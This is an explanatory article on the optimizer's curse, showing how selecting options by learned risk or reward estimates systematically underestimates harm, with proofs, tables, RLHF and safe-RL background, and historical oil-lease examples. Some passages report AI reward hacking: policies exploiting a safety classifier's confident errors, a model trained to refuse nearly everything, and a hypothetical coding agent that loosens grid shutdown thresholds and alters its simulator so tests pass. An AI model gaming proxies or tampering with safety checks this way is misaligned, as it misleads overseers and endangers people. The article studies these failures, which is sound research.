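# Optimizing against learned risk estimates and the systematic underestimation of danger

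## What does it mean to optimize against a learned estimate of risk?

Optimizing against a learned estimate of risk means choosing an option because a trained model rates it as safe. Developers do this when they cannot measure the danger of every option directly. They train a model on past examples of harm, use it to score the candidates, and keep one with a low risk score. Because every score contains some error, a search for low scores tends to turn up options whose danger the model underestimates. This is the method's main weakness, and careful training reduces it but does not remove it.

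*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes the pattern in systems that decide who gets which treatment. Even when the model is highly accurate on its training data, the optimization can exploit its remaining errors, which leaves the predicted value of the chosen rule well above its true value. Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a name introduced in *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). That paper shows that the option with the highest estimated value is on average worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

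### A case with four candidates

Suppose a company has four versions of a chatbot that answers medical questions. The true cost of a version, written c, is the share of its answers that would hurt somebody who followed them. Measuring c properly would take a doctor's verdict on a great many answers, so the company trains a cost model, which takes a question and an answer and returns the probability that the answer is harmful. Averaging over a few thousand answers gives each version an estimated cost, ĉ. A reward model scores how helpful the answers are, which gives an estimated reward, r̂. The numbers here are invented:

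| Version | Estimated reward r̂ | Estimated cost ĉ | True cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 70 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| C | 81 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| D | 85 | 4.1% | 2.9% |

Across the four versions, the cost model is right on average, because its two underestimates and its two overestimates each add up to 1.7 percentage points. But if the company picks the version with the lowest estimated cost, it gets A, which does twice as much harm as estimated, instead of B, the safest. If it picks the most helpful version with an estimated cost of at most 3%, it gets C, whose true cost is over the limit. It rejects D, which is more helpful and within the limit, because the cost model overestimates D's harm.

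Each version is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert's example is a thermostat, where the state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the policy is the rule connecting them. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and the action is a whole response.

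### The two forms of the problem

The company's first rule looks only at risk. Writing π for a policy and π̂ for the chosen one:

π̂ = arg min ĉ(π)

which means "the policy with the smallest estimated cost". Its second rule looks for reward under a limit d on the cost:

π̂ = arg max r̂(π), subject to ĉ(π) ≤ d

The second form, called a constrained Markov decision process, is standard in safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm low. Reward and cost add up over a series of steps, and the policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost under d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that both totals refer to the true dynamics of the environment, which are unknown. The limit therefore applies to c, but an algorithm that has only a learned model can enforce it only on ĉ. C in the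 table shows how a policy can meet the limit on one and exceed it on the other.

In practice researchers often turn the constraint into a price. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual version:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost, and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The two forms differ less than they appear to, because a lower estimated cost improves a policy's score in both. If the cost model underestimates a policy's cost by one unit, the policy's score rises as much as it would from λ extra units of reward.

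### How the search runs

A search over four candidates is very small. Best-of-N sampling is a larger search in which a language model produces N responses to the same prompt and the program returns the one with the best score. This process does not change the language model.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The best-known version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. An automated safety model can supply the score instead of a reward model. In the experiments in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues,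 2026), each training run took 300 steps and scored eight responses to each of 32 prompts at every step, for a total of 76,800 responses. Every step moves the language model toward responses that the scoring model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

Developers usually limit how far the policy can move. The common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy P and a starting policy Q it is

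KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

summed over all possible responses y. It is zero when both policies give every response the same probability, and it becomes large when the new policy favours responses that the old one almost never produced. RLHF typically maximizes the reward minus β times this quantity, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

When a task runs over many steps, the harm from an action may come much later. A critic is a learned estimate of the total future reward or cost that follows an action. The critic in *Safety Modulation* (2025) estimates future cost, which the method adds to the cost incurred so far. *Safety Modulation* trains the critic on the immediate cost of an action plus the critic's own estimate for the next step, so the critic learns partly from its own earlier estimates.

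### How cost and reward models are trained

The simplest training data are labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that sorts prompts and responses into safe, controversial and unsafe. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million examples, some annotated by humans and some synthetic. Several language models voted on how to label the unlabelled material. On a validation set, their votes agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) above 0.9 out of 1.

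Pairwise preferences are the other main kind of data. An annotator looks at two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The developers then assume that the probability of preferring response i to response j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first to the second. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone establish a ranking but no zero point.

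The lack of a fixed zero hardly matters for a reward model, but it matters a lot for a cost model with a limit d, because "under d" means nothing without one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for training a language model to be helpful under a limit on estimated harm, and it therefore uses two kinds of judgment. Annotators say which of two responses is more harmful, and they also label each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The training then pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

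Both kinds of model are least reliable where data are scarce. To see why, suppose a certain type of answer is harmful 10% of the time, and we estimate that rate by counting the harmful answers in a random labelled sample. With 100 answers, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which means the estimate is typically off by about that much. With 10,000 answers, the standard deviation drops to 0.3 points. Where data are scarce, a learned model can do better than counting by using information from similar cases, but only if those cases really are similar.

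Harm is often one of those regions with little data. Safety-trained language models seldom produce unsafe responses, so the Qwen Team had to generate them with models that had no safety training. This supplied more examples, but harmful text from a model without safety training may not look much like the occasional harmful answer from a safety-trained one. Copyright violations were relatively rare in the data, and the finished model identified them less accurately than any other category of harm.

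Optimization can itself lead into such regions by causing distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it must later score. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the policy that generates the responses annotators compare from the policy where optimization starts, which may differ. Even if they are the same, training moves the policy away from the responses that people labelled, so the cost model's estimates rely more and more on extrapolation.

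Developers can get some warning of this from an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. They use the disagreement between the models' estimates as a measure of uncertainty.

### Right on average, wrong on single cases

An estimate is unbiased if its overestimates and underestimates average out to zero. Any single error can still be any size.

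A safety model can be well calibrated on a fixed set of responses and still be exploitable as a reward. Lee and colleagues used Jev as their reward, a commercial safety model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On a standard test set with human labels, its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 1.4 percentage points. Yet it rated 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) as safe with at least 93% confidence, and it never made the opposite mistake with that much confidence. Good calibration allows such errors. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 responses a 3% chance of being harmful, about 30 of them should be harmful. A policy in training can learn to produce more harmful responses like these 30, because they earn almost the full reward.

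### The sign rule

Lee and colleagues set the reward to one minus the estimated probability of harm. If a response has a 30% chance of being harmful but the model estimates 2%, the reward is 0.98 instead of the correct 0.70. Underestimating the probability of harm by 0.28 raises the reward by the same amount.

For any option with cost c and estimated cost ĉ, we can define its value as v = −c and its estimated value as v̂ = −ĉ. The option with the highest estimated value is then the one with the lowest estimated cost, and because v̂ − v = c − ĉ, its value is overestimated by as much as its cost is underestimated. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a study of choosing which units in a population get a treatment, describes the optimizer as selecting units whose scores are inflated by their own estimation noise. Those scores measure value; if they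 measured cost, the noise would deflate the scores of the selected units. Corrections also change sign, so a safety margin subtracted from a reward becomes a margin added to a cost.

### Two other errors

An estimated cost can be too low for reasons that have nothing to do with selection. It helps to split the error of a policy's estimate into parts:

ĉ(π) − c(π) = b + m(π) + e(π)

The term b is a bias shared by all policies. If it is negative, it lowers the estimated cost of every policy. Such a bias arises easily. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, the resulting model moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. A constant negative bias does not change which policy has the lowest estimated cost, but it makes the reported cost too low and, if there is a cost limit, lets through policies that should have failed. It is fairly easy to detect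 by scoring a random sample of policies and comparing the scores with measured harm, and subtracting the difference corrects it. In the table that difference is zero, yet A is still twice as harmful as estimated.

The term m(π) is the gap between what the labels measure and the harm people care about. Lambert describes RLHF as relying on a proxy of this kind, since it assumes that annotators' ratings in a controlled setting mirror what users want. Annotators can also disagree about what counts as "harmful". In the study by Lee and colleagues, two annotators using the same guidelines reached an agreement score of only 0.21, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

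The remaining error, e(π), differs from policy to policy and averages zero, but selecting policies for low ĉ turns it into a systematic underestimate. The same search also favours policies with a strongly negative m, so the two errors are hard to tell apart in practice. Researchers use "overoptimization" to mean pushing a learned score past the point where true quality stops improving, whichever error is responsible. The remedies differ, though, because more labels of the same kind shrink e but leave m unchanged.

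An experiment by the Qwen Team is a nearly pure example of a badly defined objective. The team trained a small language model with a reward that depended only on whether their safety model rated the output as safe. In the mode without visible reasoning, the trained model went from refusing 12.9% of requests to refusing 96.6%. A separate safety model rated all of its responses as safe, so there is no sign that the estimate of harm was wrong. The problem was that the reward did not penalize unhelpful responses. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3%, and the separate model still rated 98.1% of the responses as safe.

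## Why is the option that looks safest, on average, less safe than it looks?

The lowest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too low, and the proof takes three lines. "Unbiased" here means that each estimate's errors would average zero if developers collected new data and retrained the model many times.

### The proof

Let i be the option with the lowest estimated cost, which the company chooses, and let j be the option with the lowest true cost. They may be the same option. Then:

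c(i) − ĉ(i)
≥ c(j) − ĉ(i)
≥ c(j) − ĉ(j)

The top line is the amount by which the chosen option is more harmful than it looks. The first step replaces c(i) with c(j), which cannot raise the total because no option is less harmful than j. The second step replaces ĉ(i) with ĉ(j), which cannot raise the total either, because no option has a lower estimate than i and we therefore subtract at least as much as before. The result is the error in the estimate for j, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the top line must average zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the same argument for values, with the signs reversed.

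In the chatbot example, the company chose A (estimated harm 1.0%, true harm 2.0%), but B was the safest option (estimated 2.0%, true 1.5%). The three lines are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 percentage points. The last is not zero because the model happened to overestimate B's harm in this single case.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the average underestimate is above zero unless the company is certain to pick the best option despite the noise. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent, equally large or normally distributed, or that the list of options is finite. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the result for any decision that minimizes an estimated cost. It uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the lowest estimate cannot be higher than the lowest of the average estimates.

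The estimate for the chosen option can be biased even when every option's estimate is unbiased, because "unbiased" describes all the estimates that repeated training would produce for an option, including those that would have led the company to reject it. A's estimate might be too high in half of the repetitions and too low in the other half, and the company mostly chooses A when the estimate is too low. In a passage quoted in the comments on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler explain that the estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the decision maker knows only the estimates when choosing.

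### Three equally good options

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

When the estimates are of costs, the lowest of the three averages −0.85. The lowest estimate is too high only if all three are, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The other seven times out of eight, the chosen option looks safer than it is.

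The 0.85 is a multiple of the standard deviation, so it carries over to other units. Suppose three chatbots each give harmful answers 10% of the time, and the company checks 100 random answers from each. The standard deviation of each measured rate is then 3 percentage points, and the best-looking chatbot will appear, on average, to give harmful answers about 7.5% of the time.

For a given amount of noise, the average gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values is largest when the options are equally good, and it narrows as their true values move apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper replaced its figures for unequal options, which were too small, but the figure of 0.85 for equal options is still correct.

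### Passing a limit

The company's second rule was to take the most helpful version with an estimated cost under a limit d. This rule still selects on the error, even though it does not look for the lowest estimate. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) study the rule for series of treatments or repairs that have to stay within a budget. They trace its weakness to the optimizer's curse, because the options that pass are disproportionately those whose costs happened to be underestimated.

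We can work out the size of the effect for a single option. Suppose its estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and its true cost is z standard deviations above the limit. To pass, it needs an error of −zσ or lower. If φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point, then:

chance of passing = 1 − Φ(z)

average underestimate if it passes = σ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

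| True cost | Chance of passing | Average underestimate if it passes | Average estimate if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ below the limit | 84% | 0.29σ | 1.29σ below the limit |
| At the limit | 50% | 0.80σ | 0.80σ below the limit |
| 1σ above the limit | 16% | 1.53σ | 0.53σ below the limit |
| 2σ above the limit | 2% | 2.37σ | 0.37σ below the limit |

More dangerous options pass less often, but their estimates are more misleading when they do. With a limit of 3% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a chatbot that is harmful 3.5% of the time passes in about one case in six. When it passes, its estimated risk averages 2.7%, which looks safe. The estimates also make it hard to tell the options that pass apart. The true risks in the table span three standard deviations, while the average estimates in the last column span less than one.

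The number of approved candidates that are actually over the limit depends on which candidates the company tests. If 90 of 100 candidates are one standard deviation above the limit and 10 are one below, about 14 of the bad candidates and 8 of the good ones will pass. Nearly two thirds of the approved candidates would then be over the limit, even though the test rejects a bad candidate 84% of the time.

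These figures describe an option that passes. The company then picks the most helpful of the passing options. The figures still hold for that pick if the cost errors are independent of each other and of the reward estimates, because the other options then provide no information about the error in its estimated cost.

Kim and Jang state the result without this condition, but it can fail when errors are shared. Suppose a company picks the most helpful version whose estimated risk is below 3%. Version X is more helpful and has a true risk of 2.9%, while version Y has a true risk of 1.0%. Half the time the test contains hard questions, which raise X's estimate by 0.5 points and Y's by 1.0. Otherwise it contains easy ones, which lower the estimates by the same amounts, so both estimates are unbiased. With easy questions X passes, and the company picks it and underestimates its risk by 0.5 points.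 With hard questions X fails, and the company picks Y and overestimates its risk by 1.0 points. On average, the company overestimates the risk of its choice by 0.25 points. The proof for picking the version with the lowest estimate holds even when errors are shared.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this calculation by having language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and keep the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions on a small set of test questions. A candidate that is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise corresponds to the third row of the table, and Hu and Tang derive the same 1.53. Their calculation covers rewrites accepted in the first round, before the test questions had been used for any earlier decision. With 16 questions, it predicted that the measured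 gain of these rewrites would overstate the true gain by 9.0 percentage points on average, and the observed figure was 9.1. The match is looser in individual settings (12.9 points observed against 7.0 predicted in one, 1.9 against 5.9 in another), but each of these results rests on only four to six rewrites.

### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

Selecting on noisy estimates can do two kinds of harm. The company may expect less harm than it gets, and it may pick an option when a better one was available. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms choose between treatments after an experiment, separate the two with a simple identity. Written for costs, it is:

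c(i) − ĉ(i) = [c(i) − c(j)] + [c(j) − ĉ(i)]

The left side is the error in the forecast for the chosen option. The first bracket is the regret, the extra harm from not choosing the safest option. The second is the unrealistic expectation, the gap between the forecast and the best result the company could have had. For chatbot A, the forecast error of 1.0 point consists of 0.5 points of regret and 0.5 points of unrealistic expectation.

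With the three equally good options, the company has no regret whichever it picks, but the forecast is still too optimistic by 0.85 standard deviations. Regret depends only on which option the company picks, and adding the same margin to every estimated cost doesn't change that pick, so the margin can correct the forecast without reducing regret. In simulations of experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected averages were the best guide to which treatment to pick whenever the treatments differed, but that they needed correcting as forecasts unless the difference was large.

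A wrong forecast can still lead to a wrong decision later. Suppose the company will release a chatbot only if its estimated cost is at most 3%. It has three versions, each with a true cost of 3.2%. Their estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A single version would pass about 25% of the time, but the version with the lowest estimate passes about 58% of the time. The harm comes from comparing that lowest estimate with the limit, since choosing among equally costly versions does none.

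With a limit, the company can also make the opposite mistake and reject an option that complies. A rejected option's estimated cost tends to be too high, because overestimating the cost makes rejection more likely. This happened to D in the chatbot example. Companies rarely find out about such mistakes, because they don't use the options they reject.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

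Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, petroleum engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in a 1971 paper about bidding for drilling rights. They wanted to know why the industry had earned so little in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Thaler's review *The Winner's Curse* (1988), they reported that leases there since 1950 had paid "something less than the local credit union". They argued that when several companies estimate the oil under the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to have overestimated the oil even if the estimates are right on average.

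The bids varied enough for this. In a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. According to the industry magazine AAPG Explorer, the Atlantic Richfield team's protection was to bid about 30% of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the other, the winner may make a profit, but a smaller one than expected. The second is closer to the optimizer's curse and has better support in the oil data. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the firms made money overall, but that 12 of 18 large bidders would have earned more by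 bidding less.

Some economists doubted that competent bidders would make this mistake. *In search of the winner's curse* (Cox and Isaac, 1984) showed that bidders with optimal strategies do not lose money on average, because they allow in advance for what winning implies about their estimates. The winning estimate is still too high, but a bidder who understands the problem can correct for it.

Many people do not allow for the effect of selection. In 48 classroom auctions that Thaler describes, business students bid for jars of coins and other objects worth $8 each. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. The students' average error was in the safe direction for a buyer, but it was not enough to cancel the effect of selection. In other experimental auctions, the lowest bid won, as it does when contractors compete for a building job. These are the closest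 to our case because the winner is likely to have underestimated a cost. Managers from construction firms did no better in them than students.

In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, while an optimizer uses one estimator to score many objects. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats both as taking the highest of several noisy estimates. If the objects are equally good and the errors are independent and the same size, the expected overestimate is the same in both cases.

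In a short 1974 note on investment projects, Keith Brown applied the idea to one decision maker with many options. He argued that if a firm considers many projects and adopts only a few, the adopted ones will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections for the full set were unbiased. Rasmusen (1992) explains in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* that this happens because firms don't adopt projects with low measured values. This is the version of the problem in which options must pass a limit, with revenue in place of cost. Rasmusen also cites a survey of finance officers at large American companies, 80% of whom thought that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. Many of them blamed deliberate exaggeration or inexperience, but selection alone could make the adopted projects earn less than forecast.

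In 1984 Richard Harrison and James March called the general pattern "postdecision surprise", meaning the difference between what a decision maker expects and what happens. Thaler illustrates their result with a university department hiring a professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely that hire is to fall short of expectations.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) cites and draws on all three of these earlier works. It proves the result for decision analysis in general and proposes a Bayesian correction.

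The statistician Andrew Gelman was also working on the problem, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, and their paper came out a year later. In a 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman writes that the two groups worked independently. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options. Gelman's group studied plans made up of many choices between two options, with one choice for each situation that might arise, and asked how good the whole plan would be.

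The second problem is closer to choosing a policy, which also has to specify an action for every situation. Suppose that in each situation the two actions are equally harmful and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated harm of the action that looks safer will then be too low by 0.56 on average. Averaging over a thousand situations does not reduce this figure, because the expected error has the same sign in each.

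## What makes the underestimate larger or smaller?

### The number of options

The more options the search considers, the more likely it is to select one with a large error. If the N options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average underestimate is σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. This maximum grows roughly like √(2 ln N), though the formula gives values that are somewhat too high. The last column below assumes that every option is truly harmful 10% of the time and that σ is 1 percentage point.

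| Options | Average underestimate | √(2 ln N) | Average estimate for the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15 | 8.5% |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 2.61 | 8.0% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72 | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 4.29 | 6.1% |

The growth is slow. Going from three options to 30 more than doubles the underestimate, but doubling it again takes more than 25,000 options.

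If the options differ in quality, a larger search also finds better ones. Arbuzov defines the reliability, λ, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, λ is also the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real, however many options there are. With λ = ½, half of the advantage is real whether there are 30 options or 10,000. A larger search therefore finds a better option but overstates its advantage by more.

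### The spacing of the true values

Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the figures printed in 2006 with the 2007 corrections:

| Spacing | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
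| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The corrected figures fall much more slowly. At a spacing of 2, a decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.21 on average.

More data can shrink the underestimate in two ways, because it reduces the noise σ and so increases the spacing, which is measured in units of σ. Suppose three chatbots are harmful 10%, 11% and 12% of the time, and σ is 1 point. The spacing is 1, and the average underestimate is 0.54 points. Four times as much data halves σ, which raises the spacing to 2 and cuts the underestimate to 0.21σ, or about 0.1 points. If the chatbots were equally harmful, the same data would only halve the underestimate, from 0.85 points to 0.42.

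### Unequal noise

A company that picks the option with the lowest estimated harm tends to pick one it has measured badly. Suppose ten options are equally harmful, and the company knows the harm of one exactly but has noisy estimates for the other nine. It will choose the well-measured option only if the errors make all nine others look worse, which happens one time in 512. Arbuzov gives this calculation for an auction in which one of ten bidders has a perfect estimate.

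The same thing can happen when the badly measured options are worse. Suppose one chatbot has a known harm rate of 10%, and ten experimental ones each have a true rate of 13%, estimated with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each experimental chatbot has a 16% chance of looking safer than the known one, but the chance that at least one does is 82%. With 50 experimental chatbots, it is above 99.9%.

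Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general result of this kind for best-of-N sampling. If the errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on a response's true quality, then as N grows, the quality of the chosen response approaches the level at which the spread is greatest. If the spread is greatest for bad responses, best-of-N ends up worse than picking at random. This happens because extreme scores depend much more on the spread of the errors than on true quality. An error of at least 10 has a probability of about 10⁻²³ where the standard deviation is 1 but about 3 in 10 million where it is 2, a difference too large for a small advantage in true quality to offset.

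Gui and colleagues simulated six settings where the score was noisiest on bad responses, and in four of them quality clearly fell before N reached 512. In one of those four, the score's ranking accuracy was still 83%. Cost models may well be noisiest on bad responses too, since they often have few labelled examples of serious harm.

### Shared errors

A bias shared by all options makes the forecast wrong without changing which option has the lowest estimate. Often the errors are only partly shared. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ and the options are equally good, selection acts only on the part of the error that differs between options, so the underestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 30 options and ρ = 0.75, it falls from 2.04σ to 1.02σ. The shared part still has a standard deviation of 0.87σ. It would average to zero over many retrainings, but the company has trained its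 model only once, so its forecast still contains whatever shared error that training produced.

Testing every candidate on the same questions can improve the comparison, because an unusually easy set of questions helps all of them, but it does not make the forecast for the winner any more reliable.

Similar options can also share errors. If 1,000 responses are small variations on ten ideas, and the model makes nearly the same error on every variation of an idea, the underestimate will be close to the 1.54σ for ten options instead of the 3.24σ for 1,000. Similarly, averaging an ensemble of models does little to reduce an error they all share.

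### Rare, very large errors

Normal distributions make very large errors almost impossible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when such errors are merely rare. They write the estimated reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential:

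e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Kwa and colleagues examine what happens to the options that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the score's error is independent of the true value, and its tail is both sufficiently heavy and much heavier than the true value's, the average true value of these options approaches that of an option picked at random. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, their average true value grows without limit.

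Suppose an option's true value V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score, which is V plus an error X, is 10. If X has the same distribution as V, the best guess is that both are 5, because two five-sigma events together are far more likely than one ten-sigma event. If X instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, one large error is much more likely than a large true value, and V averages only about 0.4. For an option that scores 100, the best guess for V is 50 with normal errors and 0.04 with heavy-tailed ones.

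The underestimate also grows faster with the number of options when errors are heavy-tailed than when they are normal. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that for a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α), the typical largest of K draws grows like K^(1/α). With α = 3, going from 10 options to 10,000 multiplies the largest error by about 10, compared with 2.5 for normal errors.

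Keeping a policy close to its starting point does not reliably prevent the underestimate. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from its starting point. Such a policy gets rewards above some very high level t with probability c/t, which adds at least about c to the average.

Suppose the probability of an error above t is t⁻³, so a policy produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion responses. Raising that to once in 1,000 adds at least 1 to the average estimated reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. Raising the probability of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶ also adds at least 1, at a divergence of only 0.00003. The true quality hardly changes in either case, because almost all responses are the same as before. If the errors were standard normal, raising the probability of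 errors above 1,000 to one in 1,000 would take a divergence of about 500.

It is unclear whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. In two of three tests the scores looked roughly normal, and the third was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the theorem that makes light tails reassuring also requires errors to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition, and suspect that this is why optimizing against them can lower true quality even when the tails are light.

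Gui and colleagues studied best-of-N when true quality has an upper limit. In theory, as N increases, quality keeps rising toward that limit if the errors are normal, levels off if they have exponential tails, and eventually returns to the average of a random response if they are heavy-tailed. In simulations with Student's t errors, quality peaked and then fell before N = 512 when the tails were heavy (2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom). With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising, although in theory it must eventually fall.

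Few such failures appeared in tests on real responses scored by learned reward models, and all of them were in code generation. But these tests used only 32 responses per prompt (N = 32). A flaw that affects the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000, so good results at 32 are weak evidence about much larger searches.

An estimated probability of harm cannot be wrong by more than 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed, but rare errors can still dominate the outcome of selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the proxy reward is too high for two bad outputs that the starting policy seldom produces. As selection becomes stronger, the average true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 as selection concentrates on one of these two outputs.

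*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies this idea to highly capable AI agents. In its model, true rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the danger comes from how rare the bad outcomes are under ordinary behaviour. In one example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for having fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either.

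Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully optimizes a fixed proxy will fall below a safety threshold that uninformed behaviour meets, unless the proxy contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also prove that weaker optimization of a suitable proxy can beat uninformed behaviour. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and an extension allows groups of outcomes with equal value. Reward models generalize in more complicated ways, so the theorem is better evidence that such failures are possible than that they are likely.

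### Continuous choices

Many designs have settings that can take any value in a range, so the number of options is infinite, and the underestimate depends instead on how many settings the optimizer can change. Suppose a system has d settings that have no effect on harm, but the company estimates each setting's effect with an independent, normal error of standard deviation σ. The company can change the settings as long as the squares of the changes add up to at most 1. The best-looking change moves each setting in proportion to its error and appears to reduce harm by about σ√d. With 100 settings, that is 10σ. By the √(2 ln N) rule, it would take e⁵⁰ separate options, or about 5 × 10²¹, to produce an error that large.

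Finance has a well-studied example in which the estimate is itself a measure of risk. An investor looks for the mix of N assets whose return varies least, using variances and correlations estimated from T days of returns. Let q = N/T, and let σ²_min be the variance of the truly safest mix. If returns are independent from day to day and N is large:

estimated variance of the chosen mix = (1 − q) · σ²_min

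realized variance of the chosen mix = σ²_min / (1 − q)

*Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009) gives these results as volatilities, which are the square roots of the variances. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) gives the estimated variance as (1 − q)² times the true variance, where q is the number of assets divided by the number of days. With half as many assets as days, the true variance is four times the estimate. As the number of assets approaches the number of days, the estimate falls to zero and the true variance grows without limit. If there are more assets than days, the investor can find a mix whose return was exactly the same on every past day. This mix looks riskless only because the investor chose its weights to cancel the past fluctuations.

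Noise in the data alone does not cause the underestimate. In simulations, *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II* found that when portfolio weights were fixed in advance, the estimated risk was very close to the true risk for both small and large numbers of assets, provided the price history was long enough.

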